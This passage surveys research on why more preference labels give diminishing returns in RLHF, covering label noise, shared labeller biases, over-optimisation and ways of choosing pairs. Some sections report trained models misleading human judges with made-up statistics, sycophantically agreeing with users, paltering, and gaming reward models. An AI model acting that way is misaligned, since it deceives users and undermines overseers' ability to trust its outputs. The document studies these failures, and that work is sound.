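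Trained policies show a similar pattern. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), win rates on two tasks fell slowly and then quickly as more labels were flipped. Below a flip rate of 30%, another ten percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. With 45% of labels wrong, the trained policies still won more than half of their comparisons, although by the formula each label was then worth a hundredth of a clean one. With completely random labels, the win rate fell below half, so training made the policy worse.

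### Errors on close pairs

Real labelling errors fall mostly on close pairs, which should do less harm than the same number of errors spread evenly. Suppose 25% of all labels disagree with the majority. If every pair splits 75–25, no preference is clear. If half of the pairs split 95–5 and the other half 55–45, a reward model can learn the clear preferences almost as well as from perfect labels. The Bradley-Terry formula already allows for disagreement on close pairs, so these errors don't shrink the gaps between scores as random flips do.

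Learning from close pairs alone is much harder, however. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) used an existing reward model as a simulated labeller that made more errors when two responses had similar scores. They trained new reward models on 40,000 of these labels and used them to choose the best of 500 responses. When the two responses in each training pair ranked in the middle of a group of ten, the new reward models often failed to choose anything better than the policy's usual output. These labels were informative in principle, but 40,000 were too few. Pairs made from the best and worst of the ten worked much better.

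Sun and colleagues also found that randomly chosen pairs were on average about as close in score as the middle-ranked ones, so ordinary data collection may have the same problem. They tried comparing responses to different prompts, which tend to differ more in quality, and this improved the reward models substantially. A simulated labeller can easily decide whether a poem is better than an answer about tax, but it isn't clear that people could do so consistently.

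The training method also affects how much labelling errors harm a reward model. Sun and colleagues compared standard Bradley-Terry training with a simpler method that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won or lost. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the simpler method did better at higher error rates, up to 38%. This is surprising because the simulated labeller made its errors exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes.

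Theory gives some idea of how much clear preferences help. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, consider a policy that always picks the response with the highest score, and calculate how much true quality it can lose because the scores are imperfect. If E is the average squared error of the scores, the loss is at most proportional to

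E^(1/(3 − 2α)),

where α runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when fewer prompts have a near-tie for the best response. Suppose more labels cut E by a factor of 1,000. With no assumption about ties (α = 0), the bound falls by a factor of 10. As α approaches 1, it falls by nearly 1,000. These are upper bounds, so real policies may do better. Near-ties slow the guaranteed progress a great deal, but the bound still falls towards zero as the scores improve.

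Labellers can also report that a pair is close in quality. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models on graded answers such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Their method learns from the data how large a score gap each grade represents, whereas Meta set the gaps for Llama 2 by hand. A single "slightly better" then trains the reward model to keep the two scores close, which would otherwise take many labels on similar pairs. The method matched or outperformed earlier ways of using grades, though its benefit depends on labellers using the grades consistently.

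Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, which nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This seems to suggest that errors on close pairs are especially harmful, but *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* found that its three types of error did similar harm at the same error rate. Wu's reversals also differ from random errors. A labeller who can't tell two responses apart would be wrong on about half of the close pairs, and the wrong labels would cancel the right ones. Wu made every label in the group wrong, so the reward model received consistent evidence for the opposite preference, and more such labels would only have strengthened that evidence.

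## Errors that more labels do not average out

Labellers can unintentionally favour a wrong answer because it sounds confident. Suppose a user asks for the year of a treaty, and one response confidently states the wrong year while the other gives the right year but sounds unsure. If 60% of labellers choose the confident response, they share an error, and collecting more labels only makes it more certain that the majority will favour the wrong response.

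| Labels collected | Chance that the majority favours the wrong response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |
| 1,001 | Almost 100% |

Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a response that gives the wrong year to one that gives the right year. With eleven labels, the majority may still favour the right year by chance. With a thousand, this is very unlikely, and the reward model learns to score the wrong response higher by about log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Training the policy magnifies this small difference. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the odds of the wrong response rise by a factor of about 58. If the starting model gave that response 20% of the time, the trained policy gives it 94% of the time.

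In general, let p be the share of labellers who choose a response, and let b be the distance between p and the share who would choose it if they knew all the relevant facts. An estimate based on n labels has an average squared error of

b² + p(1 − p)/n.

More labels shrink only the second term. If b is five percentage points and p is near one half, the two terms are equal after about 100 labels, and labels beyond the first few hundred barely improve the estimate. Real quality then plateaus, even though labellers can easily tell the two responses apart.

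The usual measurements don't reveal this plateau. Held-out labels come from the same kind of people as the training labels, so the reward model's measured accuracy keeps rising as it learns their mistake. High agreement between labellers doesn't rule out a shared mistake either. Agreement is only 52% in the treaty example, but it would be 82% if 90% of labellers made the same mistake.

### A summariser that copied

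Ziegler and colleagues trained each of their summarisation policies on about 60,000 labels. The policies mostly copied from the text they were supposed to summarise, taking whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles.

An even simpler method, which needed no labels, was to use the first three sentences of the text as the summary. The labellers preferred this to the trained policy's summary for 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

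One of the two explanations Ziegler and colleagues offer for the copying is that it is the easiest way to be accurate. They checked 30 summaries from each source and found that the policies made only supported statements in 26 and 29 of them, compared with 6 from each source for the untuned model. If this explanation is right, the labellers were following their instructions, which told them to penalise inaccuracy but never mentioned copying.

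However, that doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. The other explanation is that copied sentences are quick to spot, and labellers in a hurry treated copying as a sign of accuracy. The team retrained its reward model continuously, so some of a poor labeller's labels had already gone into training by the time the team identified that person. It later recommended collecting labels in batches to leave time for checks.

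The project also compared policies trained on different numbers of labels, which came close to testing whether more labels would have helped. On Reddit posts, the policy trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 15,000 in 79% of comparisons but lost to one trained on 30,000 in 60%. On news articles, it won 62% of comparisons against the 30,000-label policy but only 47% against the 15,000-label one. The researchers think noise affected these results, so the comparisons don't establish a plateau. The same group of labellers supplied the training labels and judged the comparisons, so a policy that had learned their habits perfectly would have looked better to them without being a better summariser.

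### Mistaking confidence for accuracy

The copying may have been specific to one set of labellers and instructions. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) looked for a more general mistake in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or cautious. Some crowdworkers rated the quality of the responses, and others marked the errors. The researchers themselves also checked 300 responses for each type of error.

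The crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers caught, and they missed more in assertive responses. They thought cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with the crowdworkers' quality ratings. Good responses may sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased.

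Asking labellers about errors separately doesn't fully solve the problem. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. They seem to have formed an overall impression first and let it influence their answers about specific errors.

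Hosking and colleagues had only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2's chat version was more assertive than the other models, but those models also differed from it in many other ways, including size and training data.

### More convincing, but no more correct?

If labellers reward confidence, a policy might learn to make its wrong answers more persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about long stories and programming problems. For each story question, a policy based on Llama 2 chose one of two answers and argued for it. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the story. They had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests.

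RLHF barely changed how often the policies were correct, but people approved of their work more often and accepted more of the wrong answers.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, people's judgements of single answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, choices by chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
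| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained policies invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. In one case, a policy supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access journals, and the person judging it cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The programs that the trained policies wrote were harder to read but often passed every test that people wrote for them.

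Only the middle row comes from preference labels. The programming reward used no human judgements. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset.

The story experiments also have a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable for the policy. The reward model never saw the stories, so it couldn't recognise a right answer, and training could only reward arguments that sounded good.

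Chandna and colleagues repeated the chatbot-user version with complete stories and a newer model, Llama 3.1, and RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but, unlike with Llama 2, didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains the lack of improvement better than the original decline.

The critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF made these policies persuasive instead of correct. It doesn't show that the corrected policy is harmless, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the evaluation with human judges. Their policy still got 28% of the questions wrong, and they didn't measure how convincing those wrong answers were. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

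According to Wen, the study's lead author, the reward model wasn't given the story because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen all of it either. Real labellers often lack the information they need too, for example when they judge 20-page research reports. If they all have to judge such reports by how plausible they sound, a million labels will give a very precise estimate of plausibility but not of accuracy.

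### Agreeing with the user

Evidence from newer models mostly concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A 2024 analysis by Sharma and colleagues found that labellers in Anthropic's dataset were more likely to choose a response if it matched the user's beliefs, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of its main chat models, because it flattered users too much. *Reward Bias Substitution* lists agreement with the user among the biases still present in leading reward models in 2026.

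Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how much training magnifies such a bias. Let p be how often the starting model agrees with a user's false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the responses that agree, m₀ the average over those that don't, and Z the average over all responses. For the best possible policy, the share of responses that agree rises by

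p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

The treaty example works the same way if the user already believes the wrong year. If the starting model agrees with the user 20% of the time (p = 20%), then m₁ = 57.7, m₀ = 1 and Z = 12.3, and agreement rises by 74 points to 94%. If the starting model had agreed only 0.1% of the time, the same reward model would have raised agreement to about 5%. The shared error therefore has much less effect on a model that already knows the facts and sticks to them.

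Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that reward models often favoured agreement with the user, and that this predicted whether policies became more sycophantic. They propose penalising responses that agree, by just enough to keep agreement from rising above its starting level. This can work for sycophancy because researchers know to look for it, but they can't design a penalty for a shared error they haven't noticed.

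*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a way to see some of these errors. Its reward model adds up scores for named qualities, so a developer can see whether sycophancy raises or lowers a response's score. Sycophancy raised the score, although the written principles behind the labels discouraged it. A developer could then prevent it from doing so. The labels came from an AI model, so the result doesn't measure what people prefer.

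Misleading language can also increase while ratings improve. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the share of a model's responses that received the top rating rose sharply after RLHF, to more than 80%. In conversations about products for sale, the model also made more unverified claims and more often misled people with true statements (paltering).

But not every bias in a reward model comes from the labellers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how well features such as length and flattery predicted the choices of people and of trained models. The average correlation was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people, so the models favoured features that people, if anything, slightly disliked. Correcting the labellers' judgments would not remove this kind of bias.

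### Labels with no preference behind them

Some labels may be neither right nor wrong because the person had no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful a request is. One person in PRISM rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. One person in PluriHarms rated a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100, and a reworded version of the request at 0.

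Such extremes were uncommon, but when people rated two PluriHarms requests that meant the same thing, their ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these changes don't average out as purely random ones would, because the less consistent half of the PluriHarms participants rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's judgement of whether the request was harmful.

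The way people use a 100-point scale could explain part of this difference. Someone who answers at random averages about 50, while someone who gives every dangerous request 100 is perfectly consistent. If most requests deserve a high rating, inconsistent people will give lower ratings on average even if they aren't more tolerant of harm. More ratings wouldn't remove this shift either, but it would come from the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent people improves the reward model.

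These were ratings on a scale, and the 18.6% figure is for value-laden questions about harm. The proportion may differ for choices between a good summary and a bad one, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that those choices are probably mostly sound.

Labellers with no real preference can change which response gets the most labels. Suppose 20% of labellers have a real preference, and 80% of them favour response A. The other 80% of labellers don't care, but 60% of them pick B because it is longer. Overall, 52% of labels favour B, although the people with an opinion prefer A by four to one. Developers can shuffle the order of the responses to cancel out a habit of picking the first one, but shuffling doesn't correct a habit of picking the longer one.

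### Order without amount

Even labellers who never make mistakes may not provide enough information. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, argue that a choice between two responses shows which is better but not by how much, and that training sometimes requires both.

Suppose a policy can either answer directly or check its work first. Two-thirds of questions are easy and one-third are tricky, but the policy can't distinguish them before it starts, so it must use one approach for all. The table gives the quality of each answer in two invented cases.

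| Question | Case 1: direct | Case 1: checked | Case 2: direct | Case 2: checked | Better answer in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 | Direct |
| Tricky | 0 | 9 | 8 | 9 | Checked |
| Average | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 3.7 | – |

A perfect labeller makes the same choices in both cases, even though checking is the better policy in case 1 and answering directly is much better in case 2. A training method that uses only these choices can't distinguish the cases, so it must get one of them wrong, however many labels it has. Standard RLHF would favour answering directly, because the labeller prefers it on two-thirds of the questions.

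Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this. They treat training as a choice among m strategies that a model learned in pretraining. They show that for any model and any training method, there is some goal for which the trained policy is worse than the best available one by a factor of at least the order of √m. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that summarising or answering questions is such a goal.

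The argument holds only if the policy cannot tell easy questions from tricky ones. If it could, it would answer the easy ones directly and check the tricky ones, and knowing the order of preference would be enough. Zhao and colleagues think that telling them apart is unrealistic in general, because a model faces far more kinds of question than it can distinguish. However, the problem would shrink as a model got better at recognising tricky questions.

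The assumption of perfect labellers also matters because, surprisingly, inconsistent labels can succeed where perfect ones fail. If labellers make more mistakes on close pairs, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the rate of mistakes indicates how far apart the responses are. Suppose each point of quality in the table adds 0.3 to the score gap. Labellers would then choose the direct answer 40% of the time in case 1 and 77% of the time in case 2, and the majority would be right both times.

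But this solution works only if mistakes become rarer as the difference in quality grows. Labellers might always notice that an answer contains needless checking but often miss that the other answer is wrong. They would then be most consistent about the smallest differences in quality. Zhao and colleagues also show that the worst-case problem returns if labellers choose each response with probability proportional to its quality, which is another reasonable form of the Bradley-Terry model.

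One experiment tested whether labels discourage checking in practice, using 50 mathematics and reasoning questions. Each question had two correct answers, one of which included a check of its own steps. An AI model took the place of human labellers, and it usually chose the answer without the check. Choosing the shorter of two correct answers is reasonable. It does harm only if the policy then stops checking on questions where a check would have prevented a mistake.

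The remedy is to collect some information about how much better one response is than another. In theory, a small number of numerical scores is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor, and that number grows only with the square of log m. Labellers could also call a tie unless one response is much better. In the table, this would remove the one-point differences and leave the right approach as the only winner in each case. Grades such as Llama 2's "significantly better" contain similar information.

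### One score for people who want different things

Differences between people can cause the same error as differences between questions. Suppose 60% of users prefer a technical explanation to a plain one, with a score gap of 2, while the other 40% find the technical one nearly useless and prefer the plain one, with a gap of 5. The plain explanation is better on average by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2, or 0.8. But 53% of labels favour the technical one, because the Bradley-Terry formula turns a gap of 2 into an 88% preference and a gap of 5 into 99%. The second group's gap is 2.5 times as large, but its preference rate is only 11 percentage points higher.

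*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies this problem with a separate Bradley-Terry model for each user. It points out that when users want different things, it isn't clear that standard methods satisfy them even on average. According to Zhao and colleagues, the paper also proves that every method of learning from these users' choices can fall short to some degree.

Nobody in this example has made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues think most disagreement between labellers is of this kind, but Ghafouri and colleagues warn that some of it may not reflect preferences at all. The two views are compatible, partly because they concern different material. Zhang and colleagues studied mostly ordinary requests, where people can have firm tastes about length and format, while the clearest failures in Ghafouri and colleagues' work involved meaningless greetings and judgements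 of harm.

Third, labellers may interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Each person would label consistently, so showing them the same pair again would not reveal the problem. Clearer instructions might remove the disagreement, so training a separate model for each person would be a poor solution.

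When people's preferences differ, a single averaged score doesn't show who wants which response, how strongly they want it, or whether people are divided. A response that everyone finds acceptable can get the same score as one that half the users love and half dislike. Lambert adds that the labeller's culture and the design of the labelling page affect the score. He cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 proof that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

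Zhang and colleagues recover some of the lost information by having the reward model predict a range of scores for each response instead of one number. When given one divisive pair of responses and one that was not, their model identified the divisive pair about 16 percentage points more often than standard reward models did. A developer could then treat divisive pairs differently, for instance by having the policy ask what the user wants. But Zhang and colleagues also found that policies that ask score lower on benchmarks with AI judges, because the judges pick a clear winner even where people are split.

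## Limits that come from the training method

Progress could also stall because training makes poor use of good labels. If so, changing the training method while keeping the same labeller should change the learning curve. If the labeller's judgement is the limit, a better method should only reach the same ceiling sooner. Most experiments that test this use a reward model as the labeller, which keeps the labeller the same across methods.

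### Over-optimisation

Training pushes a policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Early on, most of these responses really are better. Later, the reward model overrates more and more of them, so its score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues measured this over-optimisation in 2022, in the same project that found that reward models learn almost nothing from very small label sets. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a simulated labeller and treated its scores as the true quality, so they could check any response without hiring anyone.

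They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting model by the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's own responses. This is the KL divergence, the quantity that the penalty in the training reward holds down, and d is its square root. With best-of-n selection, where the reward model picks the best of n responses from an unchanged model, the gain in true quality was

R(d) = d · (α − β · d).

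For policies trained by reinforcement learning it was

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d).

Here α describes the early improvement and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the penalty.) The table uses the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and two invented values of β.

| Distance d | Best of how many responses | Gain if β = 0.2 | Gain if β = 0.15 |
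|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 1.20 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 0 | 1.25 |

At a distance of 5, responses selected using the less accurate reward model are no better than the average response, although it gives them very high scores. Lowering β by a quarter moves the peak in response quality from a distance of 2.5 to 3.3 and makes the peak a third higher.

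The team trained a reward model with 12 million parameters on different numbers of labels, and found that more labels raised the true quality and reduced over-optimisation. They found a simple formula for how α and β depend on the size of the reward model, but not on the number of labels.

The simulated labeller always chose the response it scored higher, so inconsistent labels can't explain the decline. Random noise in the reward model's scores isn't enough to explain it either. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with a third of the variance of true quality. Three-quarters of any rise in the score would then be real improvement, however high the score went. For quality to fall, the reward model must be systematically wrong about unusual responses. For example, it might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding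 length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

The KL penalty didn't help much. It made the policy stop earlier, but at any given distance from the initial policy, the true quality was no higher than without the penalty. The team warns that this result could depend on the training settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

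Over-optimisation also occurs in methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of true quality. The formula fitted well, with about half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Adding a correction for length during training did not eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

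### How the peak rises with more labels

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the missing formula relating quality to the number of labels. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses, and smaller models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on these labels. Each smaller model then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the team recorded the highest true quality it reached. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of labels. Going from a thousand labels to a million raises √(log M) by only 41%.

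The theory behind the formula holds even if labellers have no weaknesses. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, so labellers can't identify a response better than the best of those. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 responses is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.9 for the best of 10,000 and 4.4 for the best of 100,000. Each tenfold increase adds a little less than the one before because exceptional responses are rare.

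The curve kept the same shape when the labels were noisy. In one version of the experiment, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noise-free ones, and √(log M) still fitted the results well, though less closely.

A logarithm, like the one that describes reward model accuracy, fitted nearly as well. For the smallest model, the two formulas explained 99.0% and 99.2% of the variation. Neither curve levels off, but the difference between them would matter more with larger datasets. The experiment covered a 500-fold increase, from 600 labels to 300,000. Another 500-fold increase would bring the same gain again under the logarithm, but only about 77% of that gain under Aouad and colleagues' formula.

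As a rough rule, the formula also implies that the KL divergence allowed in training should grow only with log M, so a hundred times as many labels justify raising the limit by about 4.6. A team that buys more labels but keeps its old KL limit may see no benefit.

The theory assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the quality of the others, so a label gives no information about responses outside its pair. Real reward models generalise from one response to others, so the formula may fit for some other reason. The team selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy. They also chose the pairs in advance, so the theory doesn't cover methods that use earlier labels to decide what to label next.

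### More prompts, but no more labels

Reinforcement learning uses prompts but no new labels, so a curve that flattens as developers add prompts is weak evidence about whether more labels would help.

In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues trained more than 20 models with 9, 32 or 200 billion parameters. They trained reward models on both preference labels and answers marked right or wrong, then trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts. On most reasoning tests, including mathematics and programming, results improved quickly and then hardly changed, while the scores the reward model gave kept rising.

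Sampling more responses to each prompt also soon stopped helping. The table gives a 9-billion-parameter policy's average score on five tests of reasoning, programming and knowledge.

| Stage | With a 9-billion-parameter reward model | With a 32-billion one |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| After training with 4 responses per prompt | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| After training with 16 responses per prompt | 53.0 | 53.6 |

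Using a better reward model helped more than using four times as many responses did. On open-ended chat, however, the smaller reward model gave better results, and training with 16 responses per prompt made the policy noticeably worse. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model may have fitted noise in the preference labels.

Larger policies gained less from training. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. This may be partly because a stronger model starts with fewer mistakes that the reward model can detect.

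The flat results in this study came from adding prompts and responses during policy training, although Asghari and colleagues cite it as evidence that substantially more preference data brings only insignificant gains. The reward model kept getting better at picking correct solutions as Hou and colleagues gave it more data, up to 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each. New questions helped more than further solutions to the same ones. These labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the test doesn't show how more human preference labels would affect the reward model.

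Another of their results suggests that the reinforcement learning stage limits the gains from preference labels. They compared using the reward model to pick the best of several responses with training a policy on the same number of responses per prompt. Picking the best response raised scores considerably more. The reward model could evidently identify better answers than the policy learned to write, so training the policy left some of the information in the reward model's training data unused.

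### When extra prompts do harm

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an experiment at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that added 5 million new prompts to an existing set of 1 million. The average test score was 37.7, the same as with the original million. The score peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

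The reward model rated the policy's responses above the reference answers on about 90% of the new prompts. The researchers read some of the responses and found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references. The policy had learned patterns of wording that raised its score.

The researchers kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, because these left the policy more to learn and gave it fewer chances to exploit the reward model. They also trained on coding and mathematics first. With both changes, human judges' overall rating of the larger model rose from 64.4 to 67.6. When the researchers kept 20% or 50% of the new prompts, performance got worse again. But the extra prompts had higher scores, and the reward model was easier to exploit on them. The result therefore shows that adding worse prompts hurts performance, and more prompts of the same quality might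 have helped.

How long the policy kept improving depended on what supplied the reward.

| Source of the reward | How long test scores improved |
|---|---|
| A program that checks the answer | Throughout training |
| A reward model that sees a correct answer | Until about step 2,800 |
| A reward model without a correct answer | Until about step 2,100 |

The comparison is imperfect because each source covered different tasks. Still, a policy that keeps improving at tasks with reliable rewards has not lost its ability to learn.

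Shen, Liu and colleagues also looked at how scores varied with the difference in wording between responses. The checking programs often gave quite different scores to responses with nearly the same wording, whereas the reward model without correct answers gave them almost the same score. Nobody tested whether labellers could have told these responses apart, so the reward model's failure to do so doesn't establish the claim that progress stops at fine distinctions. In creative writing, similar scores may even be right, since changing a few words seldom makes a story much better.

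### Fixed responses and fresh ones

In the simplest form of RLHF, labellers compare only responses from the starting model. These labels become less useful as training changes the model, so Anthropic and Meta kept collecting labels on responses from newer versions.

Gao and colleagues worked out how much fresh responses could add. Suppose a team divides training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, and α and β stay the same throughout. Compared with a single run that covers the same total distance, the gain in true quality is higher by

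β · d · log k.

Each round starts again on the steep early part of the curve and stops before over-optimisation becomes severe. The researchers did not test this prediction, and it's probably too optimistic, since later rounds start from better policies, which have less room to improve.

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested several ways of refreshing the responses. They simulated the labeller with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scored both responses and chose between them at random, using the Bradley-Terry probability, so it was inconsistent on close pairs, as people are. Every policy started as the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google. Training used 200,000 prompts, each with one label.

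| Method | Source of the responses | When the models learn |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | The latest policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | From scratch at each replacement |
| Online | The latest policy | A little after every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | The latest policy, with pairs chosen for what they could teach | A little after every 64 labels |

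The periodic method improves as the rounds get shorter, but each round requires retraining both models. Online learning instead makes small adjustments to the existing models. With earlier online methods, however, win rates improved for a while and then suddenly collapsed.

The researchers prevented the collapse with a small change to the policy update. For a response Y in a comparison with Y′, the strength of the update is p − ½, where p is the reward model's probability that Y is better. If p is 70%, the policy becomes more likely to write Y, with a strength of 0.2, and less likely to write Y′, also with a strength of 0.2. The new method adds a small positive number ε to both:

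strength = p − ½ + ε.

With an invented ε of 0.05, the push towards the better response rises to 0.25 and the push away from the worse one falls to 0.15. Lowering the learning rate or returning to a version of the policy from before the collapse also avoided the problem but gave lower win rates. Asghari and colleagues don't explain why the added term works. One possible reason is that making a poor response less likely doesn't determine what replaces it, and the replacement could be even worse.

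To choose pairs, the method attaches 100 small networks to the reward model, adding less than 5% to its parameters. Each network separately predicts which response the labeller will choose. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs, and the labeller sees the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most.

One prompt asked whether a comment about getting water from vegetables and fruit was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variation was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the most variation was "positive" and "Neutral.", and a preference between those would give the reward model information about how to answer.

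With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched the win rate of the offline method with 200,000. Online learning without the ensemble also did much better than the offline method, so choosing the pairs accounts for only part of the gain. Online methods that updated the policy directly, without a reward model, were not competitive.

The labeller was equally good at telling responses apart in every case, so its skill can't explain why the offline method needed ten times as many labels. With the offline method, the labels went to responses that the policy was learning to stop writing. A team that used only that method could easily have concluded that more labels would help little.

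### From a simulated labeller to people

The same simulated labeller provided the training labels and judged the final policies, so the experiment can't detect the labeller's own errors, and a faster method might learn those errors faster. The simulator also applied the same standards to the 200,000th pair as to the first, without the fatigue or drift that can affect human labellers.

Others would find the result hard to check because Asghari and colleagues deliberately left out some of the details needed to reproduce it. They developed all four methods by trial and error, and the advantage could be smaller against an offline method that another team had tuned.

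They also predict that the advantage will grow to a thousandfold, so that a million labels would do the work of a billion. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to each method's win rate after n labels:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b).

Here a is the number of labels at which the policy wins half its comparisons with the baseline, and b controls how quickly it improves after that. Each time the number of labels doubles, the share of comparisons the policy loses falls by the same percentage. The formula approaches a win rate of 100%, so it assumes no lower plateau.

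The thousandfold estimate requires extending the offline curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the experiment used. If the new method has a tenfold advantage at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold advantage at a million, its b is about 2.2 times that of the old method. If the true ratio were 1.8, the advantage at a million labels would be about 230-fold. Because the curves are so flat, a small error in the fit greatly changes the prediction.

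Measuring the advantage in labels can also make a modest improvement look enormous. Suppose the offline method wins 80% of comparisons and another method wins 90% with the same number of labels. If the offline method needs a thousand times as many labels to reach 90%, the other method has a thousandfold advantage. If the offline method levelled off at 85%, no number of labels would be enough, and the advantage would be infinite.

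The tenfold result is much better supported, since both policies were within the range of the experiment. Whether it would hold with human labellers is still unknown.

### Which pairs are worth labelling?

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, proposed a different rule for choosing pairs, adapted from Swiss chess tournaments, where players with similar scores meet in each round. The rule picks pairs for which the predicted chance of winning is closest to 50%.

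One simulation tested how well the hidden values of 100 items could be recovered from comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model needed more than 17,500 random pairs to do as well as a tournament that used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. But the items had no text, and each received its own rating, so the simulation didn't test how well a reward model scores responses it has never seen, which it has to do in practice.

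Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, choose to label pairs whose winner is still uncertain. Suppose one pair's score gap is between 0.5 and 3.5 and another's is between −0.2 and 0.4. Many earlier methods would label the first pair because its range is wider, but Zhao and Jun would label the second because the winner of the first is already clear.

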